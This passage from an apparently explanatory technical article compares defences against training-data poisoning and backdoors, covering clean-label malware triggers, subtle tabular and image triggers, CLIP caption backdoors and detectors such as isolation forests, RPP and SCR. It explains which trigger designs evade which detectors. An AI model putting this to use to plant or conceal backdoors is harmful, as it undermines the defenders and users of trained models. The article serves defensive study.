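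With a clean reference set, the defender can estimate the amount of poison more directly. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the trusted scores and 3% of the suspect data exceeds it, the excess is roughly 2%, because about 1% would exceed it without any poison. With only 1,000 trusted samples, the actual share of clean data above the threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, so an excess of half a percentage point could be due to chance. The excess can also have a harmless cause, such as photographs from a different camera, and it leaves out any poison that scores below the threshold.

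It may be easier to find an upper limit on the share of poisoned samples. If outsiders could have altered only 3% of the samples, the defender can fit the detector to the other 97%, score only the 3% that were exposed, and never need to flag more than that.

### Delete, inspect or relabel

Deleting flagged samples removes little clean data when the detector flags few samples, even if many of them are clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested clean-label attacks that use no trigger and are meant to make the model misclassify one particular test image. The training set had 50,000 photographs, 500 of them poisoned. Their method found more than 480 of the 500 on average in every setting. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed at most 2% of the training set.

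In one setting, the method of Han and colleagues and another method, EPIC, both left a 5% attack success rate. EPIC removed 20,174 images on average, about 60 of them poisoned, while Han and colleagues removed 897. Comparing only attack success rates would have missed this difference.

Inspection takes more work, and how much depends directly on precision. At the decision trees' rates, with 1% of the data poisoned, a person has to inspect 13 flagged samples to find each poisoned one. Inspecting all 13,076 flagged samples at ten seconds each would take about 36 hours. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, a person would have to inspect 123 flagged samples to find each poisoned one.

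Inspecting flagged samples also works only if people can recognise the poison. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the altered samples whose labels were correct. At that rate, annotators reviewing the 998 poisoned samples that the trees flagged would return more than 850 to the training set. Against a clean-label attack, deleting flagged samples without inspecting them could therefore be safer.

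Even a few confirmed cases can improve the detector. Han and colleagues' method needs only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. It compares every other image with these, using features from a network trained on different photographs. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images at random instead of spreading them across the classes, the method removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. If inspection time is limited, it is sensible to find a few certain examples of poison, check some clean samples from every class, and score the data again.

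Relabelling keeps the sample and can make it useful. A stickered stop sign with its correct label teaches the network that the sticker doesn't matter. But somebody has to supply the right label, and a clean-label attack has no wrong label to correct. Relabelling automatically at a precision of 7.6% would be reckless, since it would put about 12 clean samples at risk of a wrong label for every poisoned one it fixed. (Li and colleagues mention a system called DataElixir that repairs both the images and their labels.)

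### When the attacker can reach the detector's data

A detector fitted to suspect data can itself be a target. In *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) measured how much poisoning damages one-class SVMs used for intrusion detection. They represented each record of system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) by how often each call occurred. They trained SVMs with a Gaussian kernel on normal records, then again after mixing in records of real attacks.

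Half of the test records were normal and half were attacks, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With the most damaging choice of poison, accuracy fell as low as 0.5 before the number of poisoned records reached a tenth of the number of normal ones. In the public dataset, that means fewer than 75 poisoned records added to about 750 normal ones. The damage may be somewhat exaggerated, because one attack type had only 91 records and the balanced test alone needed about 83, so some records probably served as both poison and test cases.

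Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to clean the SVM's training data with DBSCAN, a method that looks for dense groups:

1. Mark every record that has at least 100 others within a distance of 0.3.
2. Join neighbouring marked records into clusters, along with any unmarked records within the same distance of them.
3. Treat everything else as an outlier.
4. If there is only one cluster, delete the outliers and fit the SVM. If there are more, raise an alarm so that an expert can look.

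For one of the attack types, this restored accuracy to 0.84 at every poison level, compared with 0.85 on unpoisoned data. Straight-line distance worked best, another common distance measure reached only 0.76, and two others did not work well.

Requiring 100 neighbours may explain part of the success. A group of 75 poisoned records can't form a cluster by itself, however alike its members are, so near-copies don't make one another look normal as they do in an isolation forest. A larger group could form a second cluster, and the alarm would be justified. The rule suits data in which all the normal records form one cluster. An image set with ten classes would probably raise the alarm every time unless the defender clustered each class separately, and a varied class might still split into several clusters. Poison that lies close to clean data would join the main cluster and stay in the training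 set.

A supposedly clean reference set has the same weakness. Han and colleagues cite tests of five defences that rely on one, and all five failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was poisoned.

A defender who draws a reference set of 100 samples at random from data with 1% poison has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned sample. If that sample gets the highest score in the set, it can raise a threshold set at the 99th percentile far enough to let similar samples through. The reference set should therefore come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, such as photographs the defender took. A detector that adds accepted samples to its own training data gives the attacker another chance to poison it every time it retrains.

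### A random forest can learn the backdoor too

Using trees to detect poison is different from using them as the main model. Unlike an isolation tree, an ordinary tree is built from splits chosen to predict the labels, and a split on a trigger does this very well.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained random forests of 100 ordinary trees on 8,000 MNIST digits. They put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled those images 0. At poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the forests classified every test digit with the square as a 0. Accuracy on clean digits was 94.75% without poison and between 94.25% and 94.80% with it.

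A random forest can still pick up a small trigger, even though it normally considers only a random selection of features at each split. With scikit-learn's default of 28 candidates out of 784 pixels, about 28% of splits would have at least one of the nine trigger pixels among the candidates. A tree makes many splits, so this would soon happen in most trees.

Linear SVMs trained on the same poisoned digits also learned the backdoor, with attack success above 99.5%. When Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to up to 20% of the digits, without a trigger, the forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but this resistance to bad labels didn't protect it against the backdoor. The trigger was conspicuous and the poison rates were high, so the study doesn't establish how well forests learn subtler or rarer triggers.

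### The check after cleaning

The defender still has to check whether cleaning worked, because a backdoor can still work even after a filter detects most of the poison. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time after retraining. In a separate test, removing all the poison reduced attack success to 1.55%.

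The real trigger is usually unknown, but a planted mark, which can test the choice of features, can test the cleaning as well:

1. Mark a known number of samples in a copy of the training data, and give them all one wrong label.
2. Train a model on the copy without cleaning it. Put the mark on trusted test samples that don't belong to the target class, and measure how often the model gives the planted label.
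3. Clean the copy with the chosen detector and threshold, retrain from scratch, and measure again.
4. Clean the original data with the same settings, retrain from scratch, and compare the model's accuracy on trusted test data with that of a model trained before cleaning.

Only the model trained on the cleaned original data is a candidate for use. If inspection has revealed a suspicious pattern, the defender should also add that pattern to test samples.

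Step 2 is necessary because the mark might never have produced a backdoor. One of the attacks in Li and colleagues' tests succeeded only 0.02% of the time before any cleaning, so a low rate afterwards would not have shown that the filter worked. The number of test samples also matters. If none of 1,000 marked samples gets the planted label, the true attack success rate for that mark is probably below 0.3%.

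Clean accuracy is mainly useful for checking whether cleaning has damaged the model. It can't rule out a backdoor, since Khan and Abusaqer's forest was slightly more accurate with 5% poison than with none. A drop in accuracy also doesn't always mean that clean samples were removed by mistake. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 90% to about 70% when only poisoned samples were removed.

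Detecting the planted mark is limited evidence that the detector will find other triggers. Li and colleagues put 600 poisoned pairs from two attacks into a set of 100,000, and their filter caught all of one attack's pairs but under 5% of the other's. When they added two more attacks and kept the total at 600, the filter caught at least 90% of the pairs from three attacks but missed nearly all the pairs from the attack it had fully caught before. A planted mark could likewise change which real poison the detector finds, which is another reason to clean the original set separately.

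The poison rate can change the result too. When Li and colleagues varied the rate of one attack, their filter caught all the poison at 20% and none at the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. Yet in their main experiment, it caught all the poison from the same attack at a rate of about 0.3%. Because results can be this erratic, the defender should repeat the test at several rates, down to the lowest at which the planted mark still produces a backdoor.

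## Simple and subtle triggers in malware data

Malware classifiers provide the clearest evidence of what an isolation forest can and can't find. In two studies, researchers changed a trigger's values but kept the detector and type of data the same. The forest found every poisoned file when the values were rare, and almost none when many clean files had the same combination of values.

### Harmless programs that carry a trigger

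A security company needs tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good malware classifier. Companies often get them from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can submit a file and a pool of antivirus programs supplies the label. Severi, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) that attackers can exploit this. An attacker can't choose the labels but can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. The attacker then releases malware containing the same trigger, so that the classifier will label it harmless.

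This is a clean-label attack, so checking the labels doesn't help. When Severi and colleagues scanned the harmless programs they had altered with two commercial antivirus products, none of the labels changed.

AVID (2023), a public record of failures in AI systems, describes how variants of a ransomware program reached one such platform, VirusTotal. Somebody had generated them with a code-altering tool. Some couldn't run but still counted as members of the same ransomware family. This wasn't a clean-label attack, and it isn't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

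The classifiers in these studies classify each file without running it, using a list of numbers such as its size, its timestamp and how many web addresses it contains. For Windows programs, Severi and colleagues used EMBER, a public dataset with 2,351 such features per file and 600,000 labelled training files, half of them harmless. They trained two classifiers on it, a four-layer neural network and LightGBM, which combines 100 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

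Other classifiers were vulnerable too. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a random forest for PDF files detected only 21% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have caught. With 2% poisoned, a linear SVM for Android apps detected 43%.

### Six thousand poisoned files

To test defences, Severi and colleagues put a trigger into 6,000 harmless files, which was 1% of the training set and about 2% of the files labelled harmless. Each trigger set the values of up to 17 features that could be changed in a real program. The triggers differed in how their values compared with clean data:

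- *Rare values*: each value is among the least common in the clean files.
- *Rare combination*: some of the values may be common individually, but no clean file has all of them.
- *Common combination*: many clean files have the same values together.

The three detectors used the 32 features most important to classification. An isolation forest with default settings scored each file by how few random splits isolated it. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, looked for dense groups of files. Spectral signatures ranked files along the direction in which these features varied most, although the method normally uses a network's activations.

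Each cell gives the number of poisoned files removed, out of 6,000, followed by the number of clean files removed:

| Classifier and trigger | Isolation forest | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare values | 6,000 and 11,184 | 3,825 and 102,251 | 962 and 45,000 |
| LightGBM, rare combination | 6,000 and 11,480 | 3,372 and 93,430 | 961 and 44,999 |
| LightGBM, common combination | 204 and 8,927 | 1,607 and 115,282 | 328 and 45,000 |
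| Neural network, rare values | 6,000 and 14,512 | 3,075 and 137,597 | 906 and 45,000 |
| Neural network, rare combination | 6,000 and 15,362 | 2,499 and 125,460 | 906 and 45,000 |
| Neural network, common combination | 175 and 13,289 | 1,610 and 120,401 | 904 and 45,000 |

The forest removed all the poison in four of the six cases, but it also removed about 4% to 5% of the clean harmless files. With the rare-value trigger, the poisoned LightGBM classifier recognised only 59% of triggered malware, compared with 99% after retraining on the data the forest had cleaned.

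The forest's precision in that case was 6,000 / 17,184, or about 35%. It would be 54% if the count of clean files includes the poisoned ones, which it may, since spectral signatures removed 15% of the harmless files and 45,000 is exactly 15% of 300,000. With the common combination, precision was 204 / 9,131, or about 2.2%, only slightly better than picking files at random, because about 2% of the files labelled harmless were poisoned. For the neural network, the forest removed 13,464 files, 175 of them poisoned, while a random selection of that size would have included about 265 poisoned files.

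The other two methods did much worse on the simple triggers. HDBSCAN found 42% to 64% of the poison but also removed between about a third and nearly half of the clean harmless files. Spectral signatures removed 15% of the files and found about 15% or 16% of the poison, which is about what random deletion would have found.

The retrained classifiers' accuracy is a less reliable guide than these counts. For the neural network with the common combination, spectral signatures removed only 904 poisoned files, yet recognition of triggered malware rose from 85% to 97%. After the forest removed 175, recognition fell to 80%. The paper reports a single figure for each case, so some of these differences may be due to chance in retraining.

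The isolation forest did well on the simple triggers, although near-copies can mask one another. At a poison rate of 2% among the harmless files, a default subsample of 256 contains only about five poisoned ones. After a few splits cut off this small group, only two or three more are needed to separate its members. The experiment doesn't establish whether the forest would do as well at 10% or 20%.

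### From 2,351 features to 32

The forest's success depended on the shorter list of features. When Severi and colleagues fitted it to all the original features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows programs, 12.5% of the PDF files and none of the Android apps.

The random splits probably did not use the trigger's features because there were so many irrelevant ones. If a trigger changes 17 of 2,351 features, a path of eight random splits has about a 6% chance of using any of the 17. If the splits choose from a list of 32 features that includes eight of the 17, the chance is about 90%.

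The list of important features helps only if it includes the trigger's features, so Severi and colleagues assumed the defender knows that the attacker will use important features. The attacker and defender may still rank features differently, particularly if the defender computes the ranking from data the attacker has altered.

Selecting features is not enough for the forest to detect poisoned samples when the trigger is a common combination. The tests with that trigger also used a list of 32 features, and the forest still missed at least 96% of the poisoned samples.

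### The same contrast on newer files

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more triggers and newer files. The files came from a 2018 version of EMBER and from the 64-bit Windows programs in *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of more than 3.2 million files in six formats. The training sets had 120,000 and 208,000 files, half of them harmless. The classifier was LightGBM in every test, the poison rate was 1%, and the detectors again used 32 selected features.

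For each dataset, the researchers kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only the values. They also tried two ways of choosing which harmless files to poison, which gave four conditions. They ran each test three times and set the forest's contamination parameter to 0.02, so it flagged 2% of the files it scored.

In all four conditions, the forest found every poisoned file whose trigger used the rarest values. It found 99.7% to 100% of the files poisoned with another trigger, taken from the earlier study. For three triggers made of values that occur together in clean files, it found between 0% and 10.3% of the poisoned files, and less than 3% in most of those tests. Flagging 2% of the files at random would have found about 2% of the poisoned files.

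Three other triggers fell between these extremes. The forest found about 99% of the poisoned files for one, 79% to 90% for another and 6% to 29% for the third. Triggers therefore range from simple to subtle, and a detector that works on simple ones may miss more poisoned files as the triggers become subtler.

Some of the triggers that the forest missed still worked, although subtler triggers were often less successful. The classifiers' accuracy on clean files stayed near 98% or 99% throughout, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

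The 2% contamination setting suited the test well. If the forest scored only the files labelled harmless, 2% of them was exactly the number of poisoned files, so it could flag every poisoned file without flagging any clean ones. If it scored all the files, at least half of those it flagged were clean. Utomo and colleagues don't report which files the forest scored or how many clean files it removed. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate would need luck to choose such a good setting.

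They also ran HDBSCAN and spectral signatures. In the conditions they report, HDBSCAN found 64% to 77% of the poison for the two easiest triggers and 27% to 44% for two of the harder ones, where the forest found 1% to 29%. Clustering may therefore be the better choice against subtle triggers, depending on how many clean files it discards. In the 2020 tests, it discarded a great many.

Spectral signatures did much better, finding 59% to 98% of the poison for the easy triggers but less than 10% for the harder ones. One possible reason for the improvement is that Utomo and colleagues scaled the features first. Without scaling, the direction of greatest variation may reflect whichever feature has the largest numbers, such as file size.

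The researchers changed lists of features, not actual programs, so they didn't check whether every combination could exist in a working file. They also tested only one type of classifier. These limits cast little doubt on the forest's blind spot, because the forest uses only the features, not the classifier's predictions. They matter more for how well the attacks would work in practice.

### Rarity and consistency

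A backdoor works when the trigger consistently appears with a label in the training data, so that the classifier learns to predict the label from the trigger. The files that contain the trigger don't have to be unusual, so an isolation forest, which measures how unusual a file is, can miss them.

Suppose 3,000 of 300,000 clean harmless files share a combination of values, and an attacker adds 6,000 harmless files with the same combination. The poisoned files join a group that already existed in the clean data, bringing it to 9,000 files. Because each of their values is common, the forest's random splits are no more likely to isolate a poisoned file than a clean one. But training on these 9,000 examples can still strengthen the classifier's association between the combination and harmless files.

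Rare values make a trigger influential because hardly any other files contain them, so the association between trigger and label is consistent. They also make it easier to detect, because they put the poisoned files in a sparse part of the data, where a few splits isolate them. In the 2020 experiment, the subtle trigger, a common combination of values, was harder to find but also weaker. Before any defence, the LightGBM classifier still recognised 83% of malware with that combination, compared with 59% of malware with the rare values.

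None of the malware studies used a one-class SVM as the detector, but it would probably have the same weakness. With a Gaussian kernel, its score depends on how close a file is to the training data, and a file with common values has many close neighbours. Fitting the SVM or the forest to a clean reference set wouldn't help either, because the same combination of values would occur in that set.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem, because a defender can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without knowing something about the structure of the training data. For example, many harmless files share a version number because they came from the same compiler, and a defender can't tell from the number alone whether an attacker created the group. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature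 in the training data, instead of relying on its rarity, and derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees under that assumption.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy backdoors, in which poisoned samples look statistically normal. It cites work from 2021 and 2022 for this, so it isn't independent evidence about newer defences.

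### Clustering and repeated scoring

One newer defence comes from some of the same researchers who designed the 2020 attack. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, look for groups of similar files and then test how well a model trained on other data predicts their labels. The method doesn't require a clean reference set, which is expensive in this field because experts have to analyse the files. It relies on these assumptions instead:

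- The attacker can't control the labels, so all the poisoned files are labelled harmless and the malware samples are free of the trigger.
- The trigger uses features that are important for classification.
- Poisoned files resemble one another in those features and form small clusters.
- The largest cluster of harmless files is clean.

The procedure is:

1. Fit a decision tree to part of the data and use it to rank the features. Keep the best 16.
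2. Cluster the files labelled harmless on those features. The clustering method, OPTICS, finds dense groups and doesn't need to know their number in advance.
3. Train a classifier on the largest cluster and all the malware.
4. Measure the classifier's average loss (how badly its predictions fit the labels) on each remaining cluster.
5. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, 5% of all the clusters at a time. Retrain and repeat.
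6. Stop when 80% of the clusters are in the training data, and treat the others as suspicious.

A classifier that has not been trained on harmless files containing the trigger should have a high loss on poisoned clusters, so these clusters should be among the last added to the training data. The researchers also tried a more selective rule for the final step, which flags clusters whose loss drops unusually far when they are added. A large drop suggests that the classifier learned something from the cluster that it could not learn from any other, as it would from a group with its own trigger.

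Severi and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 EMBER files with a LightGBM classifier. With the more selective rule, and with suspicious clusters deleted, the attack success rates were:

| Poison rate | Simple triggers: before and after | Common combination: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% and 5.6% | 3.9% and 1.4% |
| 1% | 34.3% and 6.5% | 9.1% and 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% and 6.4% | 19.2% and 1.5% |
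| 4% | 98.7% and 7.0% | 49.0% and 1.5% |

These results are encouraging, especially for the common combination, which the isolation forest had almost entirely missed. The attack success rate after cleaning barely changes with the poison rate, which suggests that most of the remaining successes are ordinary classification errors and not the effect of poison that escaped the filter. But each figure averages only a few runs, and nobody seems to have compared this method with the isolation forest on the same poisoned files.

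Subtle triggers are still harder for this method. More of the poison with the common combination entered the training data before the 80% cutoff, presumably because files that resemble clean ones tend to have a low loss. The attack's success rate stayed down partly because the attack was weak.

### The costs of the newer defence

Deleting whole clusters removes unusual harmless files along with the poison. After deletion, the final classifier labelled between 2.0% and 2.4% of harmless test files as malware. At 2%, scanning a million harmless files would produce 20,000 false alarms. Security companies strictly limit these errors because each one can interrupt a customer's work and lead to an investigation.

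To keep more of the data, Severi and colleagues tried patching, which replaces the most important features of suspicious files with values from files considered clean. This lowered the classifier's false alarm rate to between 1.6% and 1.8%, but it didn't reliably stop the attack, so deletion is clearly the better choice on malware data. At 2% poison with the simple triggers and the 80% cutoff, the attack success rate rose from 59% to 68%. With the common combination at 0.5% poison and the more selective rule, it rose from 4% to 20%.

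The method also takes more computation than an isolation forest. Moving from the largest cluster to 80% of the clusters in steps of 5% requires about 16 rounds of training. The researchers first tried training a separate model for each cluster, but some datasets produced more than 1,000 clusters. Malware classifiers are usually small, so 16 rounds may be practical for a company that already retrains regularly.

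Results were less consistent on network traffic from computers infected with a botnet, where the classifier again consisted of boosted trees. The 80% cutoff reduced the attack success rate of a conspicuous trigger from 51–88% to at most 6.5%. The more selective rule, which had worked very well on malware files, left the success rate between 30% and 53% at four of the five poison rates. A defender could test both rules with a planted trigger before choosing one.

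The 80% cutoff left between 31% and 65% of the poison in the training data when the trigger was designed to resemble ordinary traffic. The cutoff also reduced the performance of the neural network tested on this data. After filtering for the conspicuous trigger, the network's F1 score was between 46% and 65%, compared with 86% to 97% for the boosted trees.

A clean reference set might help, but perhaps not enough to be worth collecting. Severi and colleagues tried Selective Amnesia on the same traffic data. This defence makes a network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on trusted samples. A trusted set 5% as large as the training set reduced attack success from about 65% to 30%, and even a 10% set didn't stop the attack completely.

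As its designers acknowledge, the clustering defence works only if the poisoned files form groups in the important features. An attacker who knew this could use poison that doesn't cluster there, though the backdoor would be weaker.

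## Tabular, image and text data, and detectors built for backdoors

The isolation forest also misses poison in data other than malware. In a 2025 test on two ordinary tables of data, it flagged exactly as many rows as the attacker had poisoned, but every flagged row was clean. Image data show a similar contrast between simple and subtle triggers. Some newer detectors measure how a trigger affects a trained network instead of how unusual a sample looks, and they catch far more of the subtle poison in their designers' own tests.

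### Census records and forest plots

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, poisoned 2% of the rows in each table. Adult Census Income describes people in 12 columns, and the task is to predict who has a high income. CovType describes plots of land in 54 columns, and the task is to predict which of seven kinds of forest grows there. The trigger kept every value within its column's normal range and the altered rows close to the table's most common values. Four kinds of model trained on the poisoned tables gave the attacker's label to 93–100% of triggered rows.

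The researchers ran an isolation forest and DBSCAN, the density-based clustering method that Zhang and colleagues used to clean an SVM's training data:

| | Adult Census Income | CovType |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 26,048 | 464,809 |
| Poisoned rows | 520 | 9,296 |
| Isolation forest: poisoned and clean rows flagged | 0 and 520 | 0 and 9,296 |
| DBSCAN: poisoned and clean rows flagged | 94 and 14,204 | 2,123 and 63,079 |

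The forest flagged exactly 2% of each table, so its contamination setting was presumably the true poison rate. It found no poisoned rows, although a random choice of 520 census rows would have included about 10, and a random choice of 9,296 CovType rows about 186. The poisoned rows must therefore have looked more ordinary than clean rows usually do, which makes sense for a trigger that moves rows towards common values.

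DBSCAN did little better. On the census table it flagged 18% of the poisoned rows and 56% of the clean ones. On CovType it flagged 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the clean ones. This is slightly better than chance, but 97% of the flagged rows were clean. Tajalli and colleagues report F1 scores below 0.02 for both tables, though their counts for CovType give about 0.057. They say results on their other datasets were similar.

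This test covers only subtle triggers. The researchers left out an older trigger that used values 10% above a column's maximum, because outlier detection would easily spot it. That seems a safe assumption, since a defender who knows each column's normal range could find such values without a forest.

Checking the labels probably wouldn't help much either. The attacker relabelled the poisoned rows, but also designed the trigger to make a model trained on clean data predict the new label. A label check could therefore miss many of these rows. For the same reason, the final model might misclassify some triggered rows even after a perfect clean-up.

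Spectral signatures, a method that inspects a network's internal representations, also failed in more than three-quarters of Tajalli and colleagues' cases, even though they gave it the true poison rate. It succeeded mostly on a table of bank-marketing records, the smallest of their five datasets.

### From a chessboard pattern to a clean-label attack

For images, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared their own detector with twelve others, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. Those two are neither SVMs nor decision trees, but they also depend on poisoned samples being separate from clean ones in the features they receive. The comparison used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, and every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time before any defence.

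Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate:

| Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 93.1% and 5.6% | 97.8% and 2.8% | 98.5% and 5.9% |
| Faint second picture | 91.8% and 4.9% | 96.4% and 5.7% | 98.8% and 6.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | 59.6% and 8.8% | 23.1% and 10.6% | 93.7% and 6.5% |
| Invisible, and different in each image | 45.5% and 4.2% | 51.2% and 7.0% | 94.6% and 7.7% |
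| Clean-label attack, Sleeper Agent | 61.3% and 5.1% | 45.6% and 17.9% | 95.0% and 16.2% |
| Clean-label attack, Narcissus | 12.1% and 8.5% | 9.3% and 26.7% | 96.1% and 19.6% |

Against Narcissus, spectral signatures were only slightly better than random deletion. Activation clustering was worse than random, because it flagged clean images almost three times as often as poisoned ones.

How well an attack evades detection is hard to predict from its design. Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to make poisoned activations overlap with clean ones. Spectral signatures still caught 84% to 86% of the poison from these attacks, and activation clustering caught 88% to 92%. Both caught far less when the trigger was a slight warping. Lin and colleagues didn't test a one-class SVM or an isolation forest, but the same overlap would affect either one if a defender fitted it to the same activations.

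These results also come from classes of equal size, which are rare in real datasets. The researchers then shrank nine of the ten classes and relabeled poisoned images from the small classes as the large one. When the small classes were half the size of the large one, detection of the chessboard pattern fell to about 56% for both older methods. When the large class was 200 times the size of the others, both methods detected almost nothing.

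Part of the reason may be the poison rate within the target class. With ten classes of 5,000 images, an overall poison rate of 0.3% means 150 poisoned images, or 2.9% of the target class. With one class of 5,000 and nine of 25, the same overall rate means about 16 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the target class. Both methods examine each class separately, so the poison gives them a much weaker signal in the second case.

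### Images with captions

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that an isolation forest can outperform existing backdoor detectors on the image-caption pairs used to train CLIP, even though subtle triggers would seem very hard for an outlier detector to find. The existing detectors were at a disadvantage because they were built for classifiers, and many of them need class labels, which CLIP's data lack.

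The best results came from variants of the local outlier factor. The simplified version compares a sample's surroundings with its neighbours' by a single ratio:

SLOF(q) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of [d(q) / d(o)]

Here d is the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour. If a suspect image's 16th neighbour is 0.6 away, and its neighbours' 16th neighbours are each 0.3 away, the score is 2. A refinement called dimensionality-aware outlier detection raises each ratio to the power of the number of directions in which the data spread out locally. With five directions, the same image would score 2⁵, or 32.

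Near-copies of a poisoned image could make its surroundings look crowded, and this is more likely at higher poison rates. An attack on CLIP can succeed with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains 0.1 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned image usually has only clean neighbours. At 1%, the batch contains about nine other poisoned images, still fewer than the 16 neighbours that the detector examines. Above about 1.6%, all 16 neighbours can be poisoned and the detector can fail, as it did in the test at 10% poison.

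Small batches therefore serve the same purpose as small subsamples in an isolation forest, and they also make the search fast. The researchers report that a defender can clean a dataset of millions of pairs within 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, presumably not counting the time to train the network. When they searched the unaltered public dataset CC3M, they found a backdoor that nobody had planted deliberately and that a popular open-source model had already learned.

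### Text

Text triggers can also be simple or subtle. When the features are word counts, a made-up word is a simple trigger because clean documents don't contain it, while an everyday phrase is a subtle one. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned film reviews with a made-up signature, and Chen, Kur and colleagues tested a one-class SVM as a detector of unsafe inputs, not backdoors. We can't infer much from either result about how an SVM or a forest would handle an everyday phrase.

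The size of the dataset may affect detection as much as the trigger does. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, regardless of the size of the training set. Suppose a detector catches all 250 and flags 0.1% of clean documents. In a collection of 100 million documents, it raises about 100,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.25%. With 250 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the same detector would raise about ten false alarms and have a precision of 96%.

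### RPP: adding noise to the image

RPP stands for randomized probability perturbation. It relies on the observation that a working trigger dominates the network's decision, so a little noise changes the prediction less than it would for an ordinary image. The procedure is:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, long enough for it to learn any backdoor.
2. Record the probabilities that the network gives to each class for a training image.
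3. Add random noise to the image and record them again. Do this three times.
4. For each noisy copy, take the largest change in any class's probability. The average of the three is the image's score.
5. Score 100 trusted images in the same way, and flag every training image whose score is no higher than the sixth-lowest trusted score.

Suppose the network gives a stickered stop sign a probability of 0.99 of being a speed-limit sign, and 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96 after noise. If no other class changes by more, the score is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.02. For an ordinary speed-limit sign, the probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.55, giving a score of 0.40. Low scores are suspicious, whereas outlier detectors usually flag high ones.

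RPP runs the network only four times per training image, and its score doesn't depend on how many similar images there are, so near-copies can't mask one another. Unequal class sizes also affect it less. When the large class was 200 times the size of the others, RPP still caught 83% of the images with the chessboard pattern, with 14% false positives. But it caught only about 42% of the poison from the two attacks by Qi and colleagues.

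In theory, RPP's false positive rate should average about 6%, because a new clean image's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 trusted scores. But it reached 19.6% against Narcissus, even with equal classes. One likely reason is that the network was trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones. Networks tend to make more confident predictions on images they were trained on, so noise may change those predictions less and give clean training images suspiciously low scores. A defender could test this by adding some of the trusted images to the training data and comparing their scores with those of the trusted images left out.

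ASSET, another purpose-built detector, caught 92.1% of the Narcissus poison at a false positive rate of 4.3%. At a poison rate of 1%, its precision would be about 18%, against 5% for RPP. Most defenders would prefer ASSET in that case, despite its slightly lower detection rate.

Detection also depends on the quality of the first network. When Lin and colleagues used a network trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 100, the detection rate fell from 98.5% to 88.1% and the false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 9.8%.

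Lin and colleagues also claim that RPP is guaranteed to catch any trigger above a certain strength. Their proof appears to establish only the converse, that if a poisoned image scores below the threshold, its trigger must have at least a certain strength. This doesn't show that every trigger of that strength produces a low score. The measured detection rates don't depend on the proof, but a defender shouldn't treat them as guaranteed.

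### SCR: subtracting what clean samples can explain

An ordinary speed-limit sign photographed at night can have activations far from the class average. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, try to remove this harmless variation before looking for poison. Their method is semantic counterfactual residualization, or SCR:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, and record its activations for every training sample and for 30 trusted samples per class.
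2. For each training sample, find the mixture of trusted samples with the same label that comes closest to its activations.
3. Subtract that mixture. What remains is the residual, the part that clean samples can't explain.
4. In each class, look for a group of samples whose residuals share a common shift.
5. Compare the size of this shift across classes, and continue only with classes where it is exceptionally large.
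6. In those classes, score each sample by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift. Flag it if it scores higher than trusted samples plausibly would.

The mixture in step 2 solves this problem for a sample with activations h:

minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ², subject to αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

Here hⱼ is the list of activations of trusted sample j, αⱼ is its weight in the mixture, and λ penalizes mixtures that rely on only a few samples. A one-class SVM also uses a weighted average of its training samples, but it keeps the same weights for every sample it scores, while SCR finds new weights for each one.

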